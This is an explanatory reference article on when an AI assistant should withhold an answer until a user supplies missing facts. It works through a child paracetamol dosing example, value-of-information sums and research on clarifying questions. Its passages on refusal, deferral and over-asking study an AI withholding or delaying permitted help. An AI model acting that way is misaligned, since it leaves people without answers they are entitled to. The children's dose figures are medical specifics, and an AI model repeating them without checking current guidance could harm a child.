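# When an AI assistant should ask for missing facts before it answers

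## What it means to ask first and answer afterwards

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which produce a fluent reply to almost any request, even one that leaves out a fact on which the right answer depends. When a fact is missing, the assistant can answer anyway, decline, or ask for the fact and wait for it before answering. Pharmacists and emergency call-takers routinely ask first. For an AI assistant, asking first is a design decision, and its drawback is that people have to answer a question before they get the answer they wanted.

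Suppose a parent in New Zealand asks an assistant how much liquid paracetamol (acetaminophen) to give a child, but mentions neither the child's weight nor the strength of the bottle. In New Zealand, the children's liquid comes in two strengths, 120 mg per 5 mL and 250 mg per 5 mL. *Paracetamol oral liquid*, a 2026 notice from Pharmac, the agency that decides which medicines the country subsidises, covers both.

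The sum itself is short. Medsafe's *How to safely give medicines to children* (2015), an archived leaflet from the national medicines regulator, works it at 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram of body weight:

volume in mL = 15 × weight in kg ÷ concentration in mg per mL

A 12 kg child therefore needs 180 mg, which is 7.5 mL of the weaker liquid or 3.6 mL of the stronger. Printed tables give slightly less. Pharmac's *Supply issue* (2022) gives 6 mL of the weaker liquid for any child of 10 to 12 kg, presumably because the dose has to suit the lightest child in that range, and Pharmac's second *Supply issue* sheet (2022) gives 3 mL of the stronger. This difference is tolerable. Mixing up the bottles is worse, because 6 mL of the stronger liquid contains 300 mg, about twice the intended dose. Pharmac warns that too much paracetamol can damage the liver, and that colour, smell and flavour don't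 indicate the dose.

A missing fact is essential if its plausible values lead to materially different right answers. Weight and strength are both essential here, but whether the child weighs 10 kg or 12 kg is not, since one row covers both. Suppose the child weighs 11 kg and the stronger bottle is in the cupboard. The right answer is then 3 mL, but the assistant has no way of knowing that.

### Six replies to the same question

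| Reply | What the parent reads | What follows for this child |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | Give 6 mL. | About double the dose, with no hint of an assumption |
| Provisional answer | Give 6 mL, assuming she weighs about 11 kg and the label reads 120 mg/5 mL. | The right dose if the parent checks the label and comes back; double if not |
| Branching answer | A table of volumes by weight and strength | 3 mL, if the parent finds the right entry |
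| Refusal | The assistant does not advise on doses. | No dose and nowhere to go |
| Deferral | Ask a pharmacist. | 3 mL, once the parent reaches one |
| Gate | What does she weigh, and what strength is on the label? The volume depends on both. | 3 mL, if the parent replies |

The guess is the only reply in the table whose errors the parent has no chance to notice. Medsafe's *How to Give Medicines to Children Safely* (2026) tells parents "Never guess the amount". An assistant's guess is in one respect worse than a parent's own, because the parent doesn't know it is a guess.

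A provisional answer is one that the assistant gives at once while stating the assumption behind it. Only the stated assumption distinguishes it from a guess and protects the reader, and a parent in a hurry may well miss it by stopping at the dose, "6 mL".

A branching answer sets out what to do under each likely value of the missing fact. Pharmac's two sheets are examples. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes something similar for language models, which would give several answers, each paired with the reading of the request it fits. The case for this is that a clarifying question (one that asks the user to fill a gap or settle a meaning) adds another round of conversation, while a long reply that tries to cover every reading tends to be wordy and to leave the readings unstated. Branching works well when there are few branches. Pharmac's sheets have seventeen weight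 rows each, so a full answer to this parent would have thirty-four entries, thirty-three of them useless and some dangerous to follow.

### What makes a reply a gate

A gate is a rule that the assistant gives no substantive answer until the person supplies specified facts. The assistant usually asks for these facts, but the person may supply them unprompted. If a parent asking about a dose of medicine starts by saying that the child weighs 11 kg and the label reads 250 mg/5 mL, the gate is already satisfied and the assistant should simply answer. If those facts are missing, the assistant should withhold the volume to give, but it can still explain where to find the strength on the label and share advice that holds for every child, such as waiting four hours between doses.

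Asking first differs from refusing because it tells the parent exactly which fact the assistant needs before it will answer. The parent can usually get that fact by checking the bathroom cabinet, whereas after a refusal they can rephrase, argue or leave.

Researchers often class both asking for missing facts and declining to answer as abstention, though they disagree about how much the term covers. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, then treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), uses a still broader definition that covers any reply that avoids a definitive answer, including a request for clarification. That definition is reasonable if the aim is to catch models that answer when they should not, but it is unhelpful to a designer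 because it treats an assistant that asks for the child's weight the same as one that simply declines to answer. For judging gates, it is more useful to define abstention narrowly, as declining to answer without seeking the information that would make an answer possible.

Deferral, which means passing the case to a human expert, also needs its own name. Yang and Wu (2026) make this point about medical models in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*. If a model can only decide or abstain, its abstentions include both cases that one more fact would settle and cases that need a clinician. Yang and Wu instead let the model decide, ask for one more piece of evidence, or defer, and after asking, it must decide or defer. A gate can therefore end in a deferral. If the parent replies that the baby weighs 4 kg, Pharmac's tables list no volume, only an instruction to ask a doctor or pharmacist. The question was still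 worth asking, because the assistant could not have known beforehand that the case needed a professional.

An optional follow-up question is easy to confuse with a gate, a question the assistant asks before it will answer, because the two may use identical words and differ only in whether they come before or after the answer. An assistant that writes "Give 6 mL" and then asks what the child weighs has asked too late, because the parent already has a number and may be holding the syringe. Studies of clarifying behaviour do not always have a category for this reply. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), for example, sorts replies into direct answers, refusals and clarifying questions, but a reply that answers and then asks has features of both a direct answer and a clarifying question.

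Pharmacology only partly determines which facts a gate should require. The NHS's *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)* gives parents volumes by age for each of the two strengths, and uses weight only for the youngest babies. The British regulator's *Paracetamol* (2011), a notice about new dosing instructions, explains that hospitals routinely dose children by weight, but parents cannot always do this at home. The instructions use age instead because every parent knows it. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2021), in *Acetaminophen Dosing Tables for Fever and Pain in Children*, tells parents to use weight, or age if they do not know the weight. It also notes that American manufacturers have moved their children's liquid to a single strength, so asking which strength is in the bottle is much less important there. A gate that requires a weight in kilograms may therefore be stricter than the official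 advice in the parent's own country, and its designer should have a reason for that.

### Underspecified and ambiguous requests

The parent's question is an underspecified request. Its meaning is clear, but it leaves out information needed to answer it. An ambiguous request can be read in more than one way. For example, "How much can she have?" could refer to a single dose or the limit for a whole day.

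Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, distinguish ambiguity from underspecification by splitting answering into two stages. The model first turns the words into a problem, with some known quantities, rules connecting them and a target to solve for, and then solves it. Ambiguity arises at the first stage, when the same words yield more than one problem. Underspecification arises at the second, when there is a single problem but some of the values are missing. In their example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the reader must say how many are left. The question is clear, but the reader can't answer it without the starting number. The paracetamol dose is underspecified in the same way, because two numbers in its formula are missing.

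A request can be ambiguous and also lack facts the assistant needs. "How much can she have?" is one example, because under either reading the assistant still needs her weight and the information on the bottle. When the assistant asks what the person meant, they already know the answer, but when it asks for a missing fact, they may have to find it out, for example by weighing her.

Underspecification is also harder to notice than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are usually visible in the request itself, whereas a missing fact leaves no trace. The model can assume a value for the fact and answer confidently without mentioning the assumption. In a longer conversation, the error carries over into later answers. If the parent then asks about a brother who weighs twice as much, an assistant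 that has wrongly assumed the weaker bottle will double its 6 mL, and both children will get the wrong dose.

That argument describes only a tendency. People write ambiguous sentences without seeing the second reading, and a model may miss it too. Some underspecified requests also contain a clue to what is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues use the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give her. The words "per kilogram" could alert a careful reader to the missing weight, even one who knows nothing about dogs or steroids. The parent's question about paracetamol contains no such clue, so the assistant has to start from what an answer would require. It must already know that the dose depends on weight and that there are two bottles it could come from.

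The person asking is poorly placed to identify the missing facts. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people often leave out what seems obvious to them, and Li and colleagues add that they may not know what the model lacks or what the task requires. Both could be true of this parent, who may not mention the child's size because they can see it, and may never have noticed that the liquid comes in two strengths.

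Authors do not use "ambiguous" and "underspecified" consistently. Much like Li and colleagues, *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, distinguishes ambiguous requests, where each reading may have a complete answer, from underspecified tasks, which cannot succeed until the missing information arrives. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts a question as underspecified when one of its words could refer to several things, which is a form of ambiguity. Kirichenko and colleagues use "underspecified" for both and distinguish missing context from unclear intent. Anyone comparing results across such studies has to check which problem the models faced.

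### Two reasons to hold an answer back

The paracetamol gate is meant to make the answer correct, while other gates determine whether the person may have the answer at all. Suppose an operator allows its assistant to discuss the dosing of a strong sedative only with clinicians, and the assistant asks each user whether they are one. The correct dose doesn't depend on the user's reply, which only determines whether the assistant may share it.

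Wen and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their account of when a model should abstain. A designer scores a request separately on whether anyone could answer it as it stands, whether answering would be compatible with human values such as safety and privacy, and how confident the model is in its response. The model abstains if any score is zero. Wen and colleagues focus on withholding an answer and say little about what the person could add to change a score, but their scheme does show that whether a request can be answered and whether it should be are separate questions.

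The two kinds of gate differ in what happens when the person's reply is false. A parent who gives the wrong weight gets the wrong volume of medicine for their own child, so they have every reason to be truthful. Someone who falsely claims to be a clinician gets an accurate dose that the operator meant to keep from them, so they have no such reason. This difference matters a good deal once people start giving less than truthful replies.

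The same test settles cases that look mixed. MedlinePlus' *Acetaminophen dosing for children* tells American parents to check with a health care provider before giving the drug to a child under two. An assistant that asks the child's age for this reason is finding out which answer is right, although it may seem to be checking whether the parent qualifies for one. For a child of eighteen months, the correct advice is to call a provider first, and a parent who lies about the age gets the wrong advice for their own child.

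If an assistant asks before answering in order to get the answer right, its designer can consider a provisional or branching answer instead. Neither alternative works when the question is meant to control access, because an answer such as "If you are a doctor, the dose is as follows" gives everyone the dose.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An assistant that guesses 6 mL has answered prematurely, because it committed to a dose before the available information supported one. A guess that happens to be right is still premature. Yang and Wu count a premature decision as unsafe only when the diagnosis is wrong, which is sensible for tallying harm. By that standard, a blind guess of 3 mL would pass because it happens to suit this child and this bottle. But another parent, with a child of the same weight and the weaker bottle, would get the same 3 mL and give half the right dose.

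The opposite error is over-asking, which means asking when the assistant already has enough information or when the reply would not change its answer. Huang and colleagues track part of this as over-questioning, where a model keeps asking after it has enough to answer. An assistant over-asks if it knows the child's weight and the medicine's strength but still asks about the flavour. Less obviously, it also over-asks if it checks whether the child weighs 10 kg or 12 kg before reading a volume off Pharmac's table. Each such question delays a dose for a child in pain and gives the parent another reason to close the window and guess.

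An assistant can easily avoid asking too many questions by never asking any. It can also avoid answering too soon by always asking for more facts, but then it would never answer. The rest of this reference weighs these two errors against each other, beginning with how to calculate when withholding an answer until the user supplies missing facts does more good than harm.

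## Deciding whether to withhold the answer

An assistant should hold an answer back when the person's reply is likely to improve the answer by more than it costs to wait. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* gives a formula for it that suits an AI assistant:

V(a) = E_o [ max_y E[ U(y) | h, a, o ] ] − max_y E[ U(y) | h ]

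Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question the assistant might ask, o is the person's reply, y is any answer the assistant could give, and U(y) is how much that answer helps this person. E is an average weighted by probability, and max_y means the assistant picks the best available answer.

Suppose the assistant knows that the child weighs 11 kg but doesn't know which bottle of paracetamol the parent has. The best answer is 6 mL if the parent replies "120 mg/5 mL" and 3 mL if the parent replies "250 mg/5 mL". The term before the minus sign is the average value of the best answer after each possible reply, weighted by how likely each reply is. The term after the minus sign is the value of the best thing the assistant could do now, without a reply.

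The "best thing now" could be a guess, a provisional answer, a branching answer or saying nothing. Once the assistant knows the weight, a branching answer needs only two lines, one for each bottle, and may be nearly as good as asking. A designer who compares a gate only with a guess will conclude far too often that the gate is worthwhile.

The value of a reply also depends on what the user is trying to do. In the paper's example, a user wants a picture of a family having breakfast, and the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. The formula scores one question at a time, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because of the questions it lets the assistant ask next.

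Before costs, the value of information is never negative for an assistant that uses replies sensibly, since it can always ignore the reply and answer as it would have anyway. The case against asking therefore rests on the cost of asking and on the people who never reply. Both fit into a short sum:

value of a gate = r × (value after a reply) + (1 − r) × (value if the person leaves) − c

where r is the share of people who reply and c is the cost of asking, averaged over everyone who sees the question. The gate is worth having if this total is higher than the value of the best immediate answer.

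### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −4 and no answer 0. A guess is right 70% of the time. Given a branching answer, 85% of people follow the right branch and the rest follow the wrong one. With a gate, where the assistant withholds the answer until the person replies, 70% of people reply, and the assistant then answers 95% of them correctly. Asking subtracts 0.05 per person.

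- Guess: 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × (−4) = −0.5
- Branching answer: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−4) = 0.25
- Gate: 0.70 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4)) − 0.05 = 0.475

Withholding the answer until the person supplies the missing facts is the best of the three options, even though nearly a third of people leave without an answer. A guess is usually right, but guessing is still worse than saying nothing.

If a wrong answer is only a nuisance, worth −0.2 instead of −4, the order changes:

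| Reply | Value if a wrong answer is worth −4 | Value if a wrong answer is worth −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | −0.5 | 0.64 |
| Branching answer | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Gate | 0.475 | 0.608 |

The gate is now the worst choice because it prevents few harmful errors and still leaves 30% of people without an answer. With these figures, the gate is better than the branching answer only if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

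The designer can also work out what share of people, r, must reply for the gate to be better than the branching answer. When a wrong answer is worth −4, each person who replies gets an answer worth 0.75 on average, so the gate is better if 0.75r − 0.05 is more than 0.25, or r is more than 40%. When a wrong answer is worth −0.2, r must be more than about 93%. Measured completion rates, covered later, are therefore as important to this decision as the model's accuracy.

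The weakest assumption in the example is that people who leave do nothing, which is why their value is set at 0. A parent with a feverish child may well guess the dose. If everyone who leaves guesses, and is right as often as the assistant would have been, the value for each of them is −0.5. The gate's value then falls from 0.475 to 0.325, and the share who must reply rises from 40% to 64%. The result could be worse still if the people who leave are the ones with unusual cases, because their guesses would be wrong more often.

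A provisional answer isn't in the table because its value depends on how many people read the assumption. If it gives the same answer as the guess, it suits 70% of people. If half of the other 30% notice that the assumption doesn't fit them and find the right answer, it does exactly as well as the branching answer.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

Software was choosing between acting and asking by expected value long before today's chatbots. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that worked with the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text how likely the user was to want the calendar. Depending on this estimate, it opened the calendar with a draft appointment, asked whether to do so, or did nothing.

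Take the choice between acting and doing nothing first. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service. Acting brings a gain, G, if the user wants it and a loss, L, if they don't, both measured against doing nothing. The two options have equal expected value when p × G = (1 − p) × L, which gives a threshold:

p* = L ÷ (L + G)

The system should act if p is above p* and otherwise leave the user alone. In the invented example, G is 1 and L is 4, so an assistant that can only guess or stay silent should guess only if it is more than 80% sure. If the loss from a wrong answer is 0.2 instead of 4, the threshold drops to about 17%.

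Besides acting or doing nothing, an assistant can ask whether the person wants the service. Horvitz observes that asking is typically better than providing a service the person doesn't want, but typically worse than providing one they do want. The system therefore has two thresholds for the probability that the person wants the service. It does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two and acts above the upper one. If asking is annoying enough, the middle range disappears and the system should never ask.

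For a gate, p becomes the probability that the assistant's best guess is right. In the invented example, a guess is worth 5p − 4 and the gate is worth 0.475 whatever p is, so guessing is better only if p is above about 0.9. With the less serious error, the threshold falls to about 0.67, so an assistant that is 70% sure should guess if its only alternative is the gate.

The lower threshold matters less for a chatbot than it did for LookOut, because a person who has typed a question clearly wants something. It still matters when errors are extremely harmful. If a wrong answer were worth less than about −18 in the example, the 5% chance of error that remains after the user replies would make even the gate worse than silence, and the assistant should decline or defer to a human expert.

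Horvitz's thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more disruptive to someone concentrating on another task, so the system should be surer before it opens one. A rushed user loses more when the system fails to help, so the system should act on weaker evidence. LookOut let users set the values of the outcomes or the two thresholds. An AI assistant could offer a similar setting for how readily it asks, at least where the user is the one harmed by a mistake.

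If the user didn't reply, LookOut waited for a time that depended on its estimate of how likely they were to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The user could still open the calendar by hand, so they lost only a convenience. When an assistant withholds its answer until the user supplies missing facts, a user who doesn't reply loses the answer, which is a much bigger loss if they have nowhere else to get it.

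When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week. Horvitz's general advice is that an uncertain system should do less, but do it correctly. An assistant that withholds only the dose, and still gives the advice that applies to every child, follows the same principle.

### How people make the same choice

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify*, tested whether people weigh uncertainty against cost in this way. In their first experiment, 125 people read short scenes. In one, a customer asked a bartender what drinks there were. The bar had two kinds of drink, with either two or four of each, and the customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one of them. Participants chose whether the bartender should ask what the customer wanted, list everything or list just one kind.

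When there were eight drinks, participants asked more often if the customer's preference was uncertain. When there were only four, uncertainty had no clear effect on asking, and participants more often listed every drink instead. A full list works much like a branching answer because it covers every preference and leaves the customer to find the right part.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the pattern with expected regret, which is how much the best immediate response loses, on average, compared with knowing what the customer wants. It equals the value of information for a question that would remove all doubt. In their fitted model, a perfectly targeted answer is worth 1. Listing four drinks loses 0.11, so the bartender never loses more than that, however uncertain the preference. Uncertainty makes a question more valuable only with the long list, where naming all eight drinks loses 0.32.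 If one preference is likely, the bartender can name only that kind of drink and lose about 0.17 on average, but if both are equally likely, the best response is to list all eight and lose 0.32.

The second experiment replaced questions with instructions. A friend might say "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In other scenes a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The 120 participants (two of whom the researchers excluded) rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask, act or respond in other ways. The rating for asking rose by about 20 points when there were two possibilities instead of one, but did not rise further with a third. The rating for acting fell by about 26 points with the second possibility and by another 8 with the third. When a mistake would be more serious, the rating for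 asking was only about 4.5 points higher.

That last effect is small, given the difference between a cabinet and a broken door. If these ratings are a fair guide, an assistant that copied human habits would ask at almost any sign of doubt and give too little weight to the stakes. But the scenes were imaginary, and the participants lost nothing by asking. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary the time a question takes or its social risks, such as looking incompetent to a superior, and a designer has to estimate both.

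### Five working conditions for a gate

Few designers will have reliable numbers for every term in the sum, but its structure yields five conditions that they can check without them:

1. The missing fact is essential. If it isn't, the value of information is zero and any cost of asking is wasted.
2. A wrong answer is costly or hard to undo. If the person will notice a mistake and can easily correct it, a guess or a provisional answer loses little.
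3. The person has the fact or can readily get it. Otherwise few people can reply, and some of those who do will make something up.
4. Delay does no harm. If it might, any urgent advice that holds in every case has to come before the question.
5. No partial answer is both safe and useful. If one is, the assistant should give it, and the gate has to improve on that answer, not on silence.

The first condition must always be met, but the other four can be weighed against one another. For example, it can make sense to withhold the answer if an error would be fairly minor but nearly all users reply to the question, or if few reply but an error would be grave and the alternatives are poor.

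The parent who gives neither the child's weight nor the medicine's strength usually meets the first four conditions. The fifth is the most debatable, because the full table of doses is useful to a careful parent but risky for a hurried one. Once the parent has given the weight, the table shrinks to two lines and the case for withholding the answer is much weaker. Someone who asks for a birthday poem without naming the recipient fails the second condition. The assistant can write the poem with a blank for the name, and a wrong assumption takes one more message to correct.

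### Can a model tell when a question would help?

A designer can check these conditions in advance for a known kind of request, but a general assistant has to judge requests nobody foresaw. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that deciding whether to ask requires identifying why the model is uncertain, as well as detecting that it is. The request may have two readings, which the user can settle, or the model may lack the information to answer, in which case asking the user doesn't help.

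Their method, INTENT-SIM, tries to isolate the uncertainty that a user could settle. The model writes a clarifying question, then plays the user and produces ten possible replies. A separate language model groups the replies that mean the same thing, and the method computes the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of replies in each group. Entropy is 0 if all the replies agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two meanings. In one of their examples, the model has to translate "There, on the trunk". Of the simulated replies, 60% mean the back of a car and 40% a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits. Another example asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. Here 80% of the replies mean awards won and 20% nominations, which gives 0.72 bits, so the method ranks the translation as the better case for a question.

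Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM with GPT-3 and two LLaMA-2 models, all long superseded, on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They scored how well each method separated requests where clarification would improve the answer from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. INTENT-SIM had the best score in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. With GPT-3 on question answering, asking about the 30% of requests it ranked highest gave 49% of the improvement that asking about all of them would give. With the smaller LLaMA-2 model on the same task, it gave 26%, slightly less than the 30% expected from picking requests at random.

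The test also favored asking, because every simulated user replied and the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the intended readings when it wrote the clarifying questions and replies. Even so, clarifying every request raised GPT-3's question-answering score only from 51.8% to 61.8%. It lowered the smaller LLaMA-2 model's translation score from 50.0% to 43.2%, so a weak model can do worse after a reply, unlike the formula's ideal assistant, which uses replies sensibly.

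Newer models may well estimate this better, but entropy still wouldn't measure how serious an error would be. If an assistant asked which flavour of paracetamol a parent had, the simulated replies might vary widely without changing the dose. If it asked which strength, nearly all the replies might name the weaker bottle, but a child whose parent had the stronger one could get double the dose if the assistant didn't ask. Where a designer already knows that a fact is essential and that errors are serious, a fixed rule to ask for it is safer than estimating whether to ask in each conversation.

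### What developers tell their models

AI developers' published instructions on when their models should ask are general and leave most of the judgment to the model. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told them to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example of what could go wrong was an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". This is close to value-of-information reasoning, since the decision to ask depends on which actions a wrong assumption would spoil.

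The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI reorganised its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Commenting on the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a model facing an ambiguous question should cover all the possibilities if it can, check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification as needed. In effect, this favours a branching answer to an ambiguous question where one is possible. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

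Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more weight on judgement than on rules. It asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and it treats unhelpfulness as a real drawback, though sometimes an acceptable one. For long tasks, it warns that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, but says that a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. This matches the condition that errors be serious or hard to undo.

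Both companies thus treat asking as one option among several and discourage confident assumptions about what a person wants. Phrases such as "as appropriate" can't guarantee that a model will ask for a child's weight every time. An operator that needs that guarantee has to build the requirement into its own product.

### Two designs in European investment law

European investment law has both a strict rule about missing client information and a milder alternative. Under the suitability test in MiFID II, the European Union's 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments, a firm that gives investment advice must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives, including how much loss the client can bear. If the firm doesn't obtain this information, the rules that accompany the directive forbid it to recommend anything.

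A lighter test, called appropriateness, covers many services in which the client chooses the product and the firm gives no advice. The firm asks only about the client's knowledge and experience. If the client won't answer, the firm must warn that it cannot judge whether the product is appropriate, and it may then go ahead. The firm can skip the test for simple products that clients order on their own initiative, as long as it tells them so.

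What the firm needs to know depends on who chooses the product. To recommend one, the firm must judge what suits the client, which it can't do without knowing the client's circumstances. A client who has already chosen a product needs the firm only to carry out the order, so the firm can give a warning and leave the decision to the client. An AI assistant could make the same distinction. It would ask about a user's savings, debts and plans before answering "Which fund should I put my savings in?", but would answer "How do I buy this fund?" without asking, adding a warning if the fund is risky.

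With warn-and-proceed, as with a provisional answer, people may not read the warning. The approach suits decisions that mainly affect the person making them. It suits a parent's question about a child's paracetamol dose less well, because the child bears the consequences.

### The case for answering at once

The first argument against gates is about autonomy. An adult who asks a question has usually decided what they want to know and how much effort it deserves. A gate overrides that decision and makes help conditional on compliance. The −4 in the invented example is the designer's valuation, which the user may not share. Someone who wants a rough figure for a budget may be content with an answer that is right 70% of the time. The current Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting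 its own judgment". A designer who withholds an answer until people explain themselves risks doing something similar.

Withholding an answer until the user supplies the missing facts also delays everyone, including the majority for whom the obvious guess would have been right. The people least able to wait may also have the most at stake, such as a parent holding a crying child at three in the morning. If the parent gives up and guesses, the assistant has avoided giving a wrong answer but left the child at risk.

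Privacy may be the strongest argument against withholding the answer. The facts that change an answer are often the ones people least want to type into a company's product, such as a pregnancy, a debt, an HIV diagnosis, or their immigration status. An answer that covers each case lets readers find the one that applies to them without disclosing it. When the assistant requires the facts first, people with good reason to fear disclosing them are the most likely to leave.

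These arguments justify answering by default. For most requests, errors would have minor consequences, and a provisional or branching answer can handle them without delaying the user or asking them to disclose anything. The arguments are weaker against withholding an answer when all five conditions are met. Autonomy gives people a claim to decide about their own risks, but not to expose a child to an overdose, and an answer of "6 mL" based on a hidden guess doesn't help anyone decide. Speed matters less when correcting a wrong answer would take longer than answering a question.

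Privacy concerns are harder to answer because people give up some privacy even when the question is necessary. The assistant can limit this loss by asking only for facts the answer depends on. An assistant asked whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy doesn't need a due date if the advice is the same throughout. It can also explain why it is asking and let people decline. If they decline, it should give advice for each possible case, provided they can use it safely. Otherwise, it should tell them which fact matters and who else could help, such as a pharmacist or doctor they trust.

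## Working out which facts are essential

Before an assistant can ask only for the facts an answer depends on, someone has to work out which facts those are. This is easy for a dose of paracetamol, because the formula has only two unknowns, weight and concentration. Most requests have no formula, and a designer who lists the facts from memory may miss an essential one and include several unnecessary ones.

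Huang and colleagues define what a correct list would contain. Like Li and colleagues, they treat a request as a set of variables, some known and some missing, along with rules (called constraints) that connect the variables, and a target to solve for. The assistant has enough to answer if every combination of missing values that obeys the constraints gives the same value for the target.

A sufficient set is a group of missing facts that together settle the answer, whatever their values turn out to be. The set is minimal if no smaller group would settle the answer, and its size, k, is the number of facts the assistant still needs. For the paracetamol dose, weight and strength form a minimal sufficient set, so k is 2. Adding the flavour leaves the set sufficient but no longer minimal. Once the parent has given the weight, k falls to 1.

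A request can have more than one minimal sufficient set of facts. Of the logic puzzles that Huang and colleagues built, 97% had several such sets, and the average was about eight. A designer can then choose the set that people find easiest to supply. For example, a child's dose volume can be found from age and medicine strength in the NHS's tables, or from weight and strength in Pharmac's. Age is the easier fact to ask for because every parent knows it.

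### When one fact is enough

Huang and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a guessing game. The player knows only that an animal can swim, which leaves four candidates. The player can ask about three traits.

| Animal | Gills | Lays eggs | Feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Yes | Some species | No |
| Dolphin | No | No | No |
| Penguin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turtle | No | Yes | No |

No two of these traits tell all four animals apart, so k is 3. But if the animal is a shark, the question about gills is enough, because none of the others has gills. Huang and colleagues write that identifying a penguin takes all three questions, but this seems to be a slip, since a player who learns that the animal has feathers can stop there. Identifying a turtle does take all three, because without the question about gills it could be an egg-laying shark, without the one about eggs it could be a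 dolphin, and without the one about feathers it could be a penguin.

So k is a worst case, and a particular request may need fewer facts. With paracetamol, the strength doesn't matter for a 4 kg baby, because Pharmac's tables give the same advice for every strength, which is to ask a doctor or pharmacist. An assistant that insisted on knowing both the weight and the strength before considering either would make this parent find the bottle unnecessarily.

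### Can a model find the missing facts?

Li and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which one missing fact is enough to determine the answer. Each problem in their benchmark, QuestBench, lacks such a fact, and the model chooses from a list of questions to ask. The problems cover school mathematics (in words and as equations), logic puzzles, and planning how to stack blocks. The best models of early 2025 chose a right question in more than 90% of the mathematics problems, but in only about half of the logic puzzles and slightly fewer of the block problems.

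Weak reasoning doesn't fully explain those scores. A model's score for picking the question hardly changed when Li and colleagues counted only the logic puzzles it could solve once given the missing fact. The ability to notice a gap was also only weakly related to the ability to identify it, with a rank correlation between 0.09 and 0.29 (1 would mean the two rose and fell together).

A problem with several missing facts becomes a problem with one missing fact after the assistant has asked all but one of the right questions. Li and colleagues therefore regard accuracy on problems with one missing fact as a ceiling for accuracy on problems with several. MT-InfoSeek, which Huang and colleagues released in August 2026, directly tests problems with several missing facts. It has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The biology problems concern networks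 of genes that switch one another on and off, the medical problems follow 59 diagnostic decision trees from textbooks and guidelines, and the general-knowledge problems are games of Twenty Questions.

These problems yield 9,006 task instances, because one problem can have several versions that start with the same information but have different right answers. A model that always gives the most likely answer will get some versions wrong. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open-weight models. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

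On the logic puzzles, models almost never treated an incomplete problem as complete. They were much worse at counting the missing facts. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of puzzles with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three. With two facts missing, models undercounted about four times as often as they overcounted.

Naming the facts was harder still. Models could choose up to four, and none named exactly the right pair in more than 40% of the two-fact puzzles. Telling them how many to choose helped only a little. Exact matching is strict because it gives no credit for naming the right pair plus an extra fact. For a gate, asking an extra question is usually a smaller mistake than missing one. But GPT-5's lists included only about half of the right facts, so omissions were a large part of the problem.

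GPT-5 did far better when it could ask for one fact at a time and read each reply. On puzzles with three missing facts, it named the exact set in advance only 17.5% of the time, but it gathered enough to settle the answer in 95.5% of tasks when it asked one question at a time. It asked 4.7 questions on average and usually kept asking after it had enough. Other models also tended to gather more when they spread the same number of questions over several turns, and most recovered well from a poor first question if the second was good. In the mathematics problems, however, some models that could ask for only one fact per turn stopped too soon and guessed.

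Huang and colleagues also tried a crude gate on three-fact puzzles, rejecting any answer that a model gave before it had asked three questions. One Qwen model then gathered enough facts in 53.2% of tasks, up from 27.5%, while GPT-5-mini improved only from 85.8% to 88.7%, which could be due to chance. The Qwen model still gathered too few facts in nearly half its tasks, because it could satisfy the rule with three useless questions. A gate that requires specific facts prevents this, provided that the designer has chosen the right ones.

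### Having enough to answer

The percentages of tasks in which a model "gathered enough" come from a metric called final sufficiency. It measures whether the facts the assistant had by the end of the conversation were enough to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gave. Final accuracy measures only whether that answer was right.

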